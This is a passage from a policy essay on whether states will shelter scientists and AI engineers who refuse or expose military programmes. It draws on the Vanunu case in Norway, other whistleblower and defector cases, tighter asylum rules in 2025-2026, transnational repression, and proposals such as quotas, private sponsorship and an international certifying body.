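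Vanunu applied again within days of the 2008 reports, this time directly to Prime Minister Jens Stoltenberg, who led a centre-left government. An Israeli diplomat told a Norwegian newspaper that granting asylum would interfere in Israel's internal affairs. The new minister, Bjarne Håkon Hanssen, replied that Norway couldn't give asylum to someone living elsewhere and that it was "not timely" to consider Vanunu while he couldn't leave Israel. He added that the government had raised the case abroad several times. The rector of the University of Tromsø offered Vanunu a job (The Irish Times' *Israeli dissident seeks Norway asylum*).

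Norway eventually approved Vanunu's move on family grounds instead, which required no judgement on Israel's conduct. In 2015 he married a Norwegian professor, Kristin Joachimsen, and applied to join her. The immigration agency agreed in 2017, when Solberg was prime minister. The Local's *Norway agrees to host Israeli nuclear whistleblower* (2017) quotes Joachimsen: "it's the family values that won over".

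Vanunu still couldn't leave Israel. In December 2019 Israel's Supreme Court rejected his appeal against the travel ban on the grounds that he would almost certainly publish more secrets, although what he knew was more than thirty years old. In July 2024 he wrote that Israel had renewed the restrictions for another year.

Norway's conduct closely fits the prediction for an ally's whistleblower, including the use of a technicality. Politics explains only part of the refusal, though, because the rule about applying from abroad was real and two governments of different parties relied on it. Israel's exit ban would probably have kept the whistleblower from leaving even if Norway had been eager to accept him. The reported override is the best evidence that politics made a difference, because it suggests that officials who looked only at the merits would have said yes.

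### When a state shelters an ally's whistleblower

The prediction has exceptions. A French court refused to extradite the MI5 officer David Shayler, and Spanish courts refused to extradite Hervé Falciani to Switzerland in 2013 and again in 2018. Falciani had taken client data from HSBC's private bank in Geneva, and a Swiss court sentenced him to five years in prison for economic espionage. Spain had also gained something from his leak, because the data had helped several European governments, including Spain's, pursue tax evaders.

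Judges decided the French and Spanish cases, while a minister reportedly decided the Norwegian one. Judges can ignore diplomatic pressure more easily than ministers can. An engineer who exposes an ally's program would therefore be safer in a country where courts make the final decision on extradition, even if its government is no friendlier. He still has to reach that country, though, and its courts can't order another state to let him leave.

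Allied governments have been more willing to admit people who only refuse to take part. During the Vietnam War, Canada admitted tens of thousands of American draft resisters and deserters, mostly as ordinary immigrants, and remained a close ally of the United States. Neutral Sweden openly welcomed about 800 deserters and draft resisters and gave them asylum, and its relations with the United States suffered badly. A scientist who refuses to work for an allied government probably has better prospects if the host country can admit her as an ordinary skilled migrant.

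### The recruitment problem

A host country that is also competing in AI may want an engineer to build for it what she refused to build at home. CNA's *Talent, not technology, is reshaping the US-China AI race* (2026) reports that the United States and China increasingly compete over researchers and engineers. After the Second World War, the United States brought over about 1,600 German scientists and technicians, and American officials played down Nazi records so that recruits could enter the country. The recruits included Wernher von Braun, who had developed the V-2 rocket using slave labour.

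Suppose the engineer left a laboratory that chooses bombing targets, and her new country offers her a salary, a house and a job on its own targeting project. If she accepts, her refusal will only have moved her work to another country. If she declines, she may lose a visa that depends on the job and be sent home to the punishment she escaped.

Making protection conditional on cooperation gives the host country a reason to pay, and a long interview helps to identify spies. Voters may also accept the expense more easily if their country gets something in return. But a condition like the one in the unsuccessful American bill for Iraqi scientists excludes a scientist who refuses, and if she does cooperate, her government's accusation that she betrayed her country becomes true.

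Under unconditional protection, the host government considers only the danger the engineer faces, which is how refugee law is supposed to work, and she is free to decide what she works on. But the host gives up most of the benefits of admitting her and keeps all the risks, so it will probably offer fewer places. As a compromise, it could decide on her status before any intelligence officer may approach her, and give her a visa that doesn't depend on an employer or a field of research. She could then choose whether to talk or take a defence job. Intelligence services would dislike the delay, because information about an AI program goes out of date quickly.

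A neutral state with no large AI program of its own suits the refuser best, because it has little reason to recruit her and her government would find it harder to call her a defector. But whether a state is neutral depends on which government she is fleeing. Norway wasn't competing with Israel to build nuclear weapons, but it cared about Israeli and American opinion. Jackson and Atkinson describe Norway and Sweden as countries that take refugees partly to earn a humanitarian reputation, but both countries turned Vanunu away.

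The same study recommends that organisations with limited resources press the persecuting state's enemy to take the refugees, because the enemy has the most to gain. This is close to the opposite of neutral hosting. It is probably sound advice for a whistleblower who wants publicity and is in immediate danger.

### The case for secrecy

The government that loses a scientist may have a reasonable complaint. Every state keeps some military research secret, and a single scientist has no mandate to decide what to disclose. She may also misunderstand the program. To that government, a country that shelters another country's leakers while jailing its own is just encouraging espionage.

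The complaint is weaker when a scientist has revealed only what the police do with a system, not how it works. A foreign government can also refuse to return a leaker to face an unfair trial without approving of the leak. A host that wants to be consistent should give its own leakers a fair trial and a public-interest defence, which many democracies don't do.

Officials in host countries may also worry that protection rewards leaking. If each leak earns a visa, people with grievances will copy files, including some that belong to the host's allies. Hosts can reduce that incentive by not rewarding people for how many secrets they bring, but they can't remove it, because safety abroad is itself valuable to anyone who wants to emigrate.

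Protecting these scientists might also speed up the development of a dangerous technology. An engineer who leaves one country's program and joins another's brings years of experience, even if she takes no documents. Assigning her to work on medical scans reduces this risk only somewhat, because better methods for training one kind of model often improve others. The risk is a good reason for host countries to keep refugees out of military laboratories, but it would justify turning them away only if they were safe at home.

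Suspicion of spying can harm the host country as well. The American military cleared Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist, for secret work during the Second World War, although he wasn't a citizen (ChinaFile's *The American-Trained Rocket Scientist Who Shaped China’s Surveillance System* (2022)). In 1950 American officials accused him of communist sympathies and took away his clearance. No one ever proved that he had spied, but the government kept him in the country for five years and then let him go to China, where he led the missile program.

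### Tighter asylum rules in 2025 and 2026

Asylum decisions depend on immigration policy as well as rivalry between governments. In these years, US immigration officers detained Guan Heng, who had filmed the camps in Xinjiang, and the human rights lawyer Wu Shaoping, although rivalry with China should have helped Chinese dissidents. The government evidently wanted to increase deportations more than it wanted to embarrass China, at least until Guan's case reached Congress.

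The United States set its refugee limit for the year ending September 2026 at 7,500, the lowest ever, and reserved most of the places for white South Africans. In late November 2025 it also stopped deciding asylum applications made to its immigration service, after an Afghan man shot two National Guard soldiers in Washington. Immigration judges belong to a different department and kept working, so Guan could still win his case in January. A scientist who had applied to the immigration service before anyone tried to deport her could have her claim frozen.

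Government lawyers have also asked judges to dismiss claims without a hearing when a third country has agreed to take the applicant. Markovich reported that, as of October 2026, two court disputes could still change who is eligible for asylum and what safeguards people have before being deported to a third country. An AI engineer sent to a poor country with close ties to China might be in as much danger there as at home.

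Academic standing gives little protection from arrest. On 19 November 2026, immigration officers detained Eva Yi Xie, a doctoral student in neuroscience at Princeton, at a Washington airport after a conference. She had come from China with her parents at 14, and the government cited a deadline from 2016. Her lawyer says the family applied for asylum within a year of arriving, she has a valid work permit, and a court had scheduled her hearing for January 2028 (Zhu, 2026, in *The Business of Selling a Political Persecution Story*).

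New EU asylum rules took effect in June 2026. Officials must use a fast border procedure for several groups, including people they consider a security danger, and may hold them near the border for weeks. An engineer they suspected because of her old laboratory would have to explain a complicated case quickly, perhaps without her documents. Member states may also send applicants to a safe third country with which they have no connection, if that country has agreed to take them. The EU lists India as a safe country of origin, so an Indian engineer would have to overcome a presumption that she doesn't need protection.

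Britain announced in November 2025 that refugees would receive status for only 30 months at a time and would normally wait 20 years for permanent residence. A scientist's home government could wait until her status came up for review and then promise that she would be safe. Britain also promised small new routes for refugee students and skilled refugees, which might suit an engineer better than asylum if she can reach a country where she can apply.

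### Threats to scientists in exile

Freedom House, an American research group, counted 1,219 physical attacks on exiles between 2014 and 2024, including killings, abductions, detentions and unlawful deportations. Forty-eight governments were responsible, and China accounted for more than a fifth of the cases. The count leaves out threats to relatives and online harassment, which are far more common, and it misses unreported attacks.

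Governments also use less obvious methods. Ma Ju, a Hui Muslim critic of the Chinese government, was waiting for a decision on his asylum claim when a lawyer served him with a lawsuit at his Long Island home on Christmas Eve 2023. *He escaped China. Harassment followed him to a New York courtroom* (Tsai, 2025) investigates whether Beijing is using American courts against its critics. A lawsuit can exhaust an exile's savings even if he wins. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) describes two cyber-espionage campaigns against Tibetans around the world. An exiled engineer would be an obvious target for the same kind of spying, because her messages might show which former colleagues were thinking of leaving.

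Host governments protect exiles unevenly. American prosecutors charged two men in 2023 with running a secret Chinese police station in Manhattan, and one pleaded guilty. But in February 2025 the Justice Department disbanded the FBI task force that investigated foreign influence operations. In its report on Guan's detention, CPJ quoted a critic who accused the United States of "casting itself as a conduit for transnational repression". Exiles waiting for asylum are especially exposed because they may be too afraid of deportation to call the police.

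Israeli agents abducted Vanunu in Italy after he had been staying in Britain. Both countries had friendly relations with Israel, and neither secured his return. A whistleblower may therefore need police protection as soon as he contacts a newspaper, even in a country on good terms with his government.

### Designs that could weaken these limits

A group of countries could divide the scientists among themselves by a fixed formula. No single government would then be choosing to offend the home state, which would find it harder to retaliate against ten countries than against one. But the EU's experience with quotas is discouraging. In 2015 its members agreed to move up to 160,000 asylum seekers out of Italy and Greece, but they moved only about 35,000, and Hungary and Poland took none. A scheme for a few dozen scientists a year would face much less opposition from voters, though perhaps more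 from diplomats. Countries that wanted to avoid a quarrel could pay for places elsewhere, as the new EU rules allow.

Private donors could pay the scientists' salaries. Canada has let private groups sponsor refugees since the late 1970s, and they have brought in more than 300,000 people. AI companies are the obvious donors, but many of them sell to governments and want to hire the same engineers, which would bring back the recruitment problem. An independent fund would be safer if donors had no say over who received the money or what they worked on. The scientists would still need visas, so this design works only in a country that is already willing to admit them.

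An international body could examine claims in confidence and certify that someone is a scientist, has refused or exposed a program, and is in danger. If the scientist's home country protested, the host government could reply that independent experts had made the finding. The League of Nations did something comparable after 1922 with the Nansen passport, a travel document for stateless refugees that more than fifty governments eventually recognised. The new body would have to keep its files from the states that funded it, and it would be a prime target for spies. It could also certify people before they left home, which asylum officials can't do.

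A certificate alone would probably not have helped Vanunu, because Norway's immigration authority had reportedly accepted his claim before the minister refused it. Countries that joined such a scheme would also have to limit their ministers' power to refuse on foreign policy grounds, for example by making them justify each refusal to a court.
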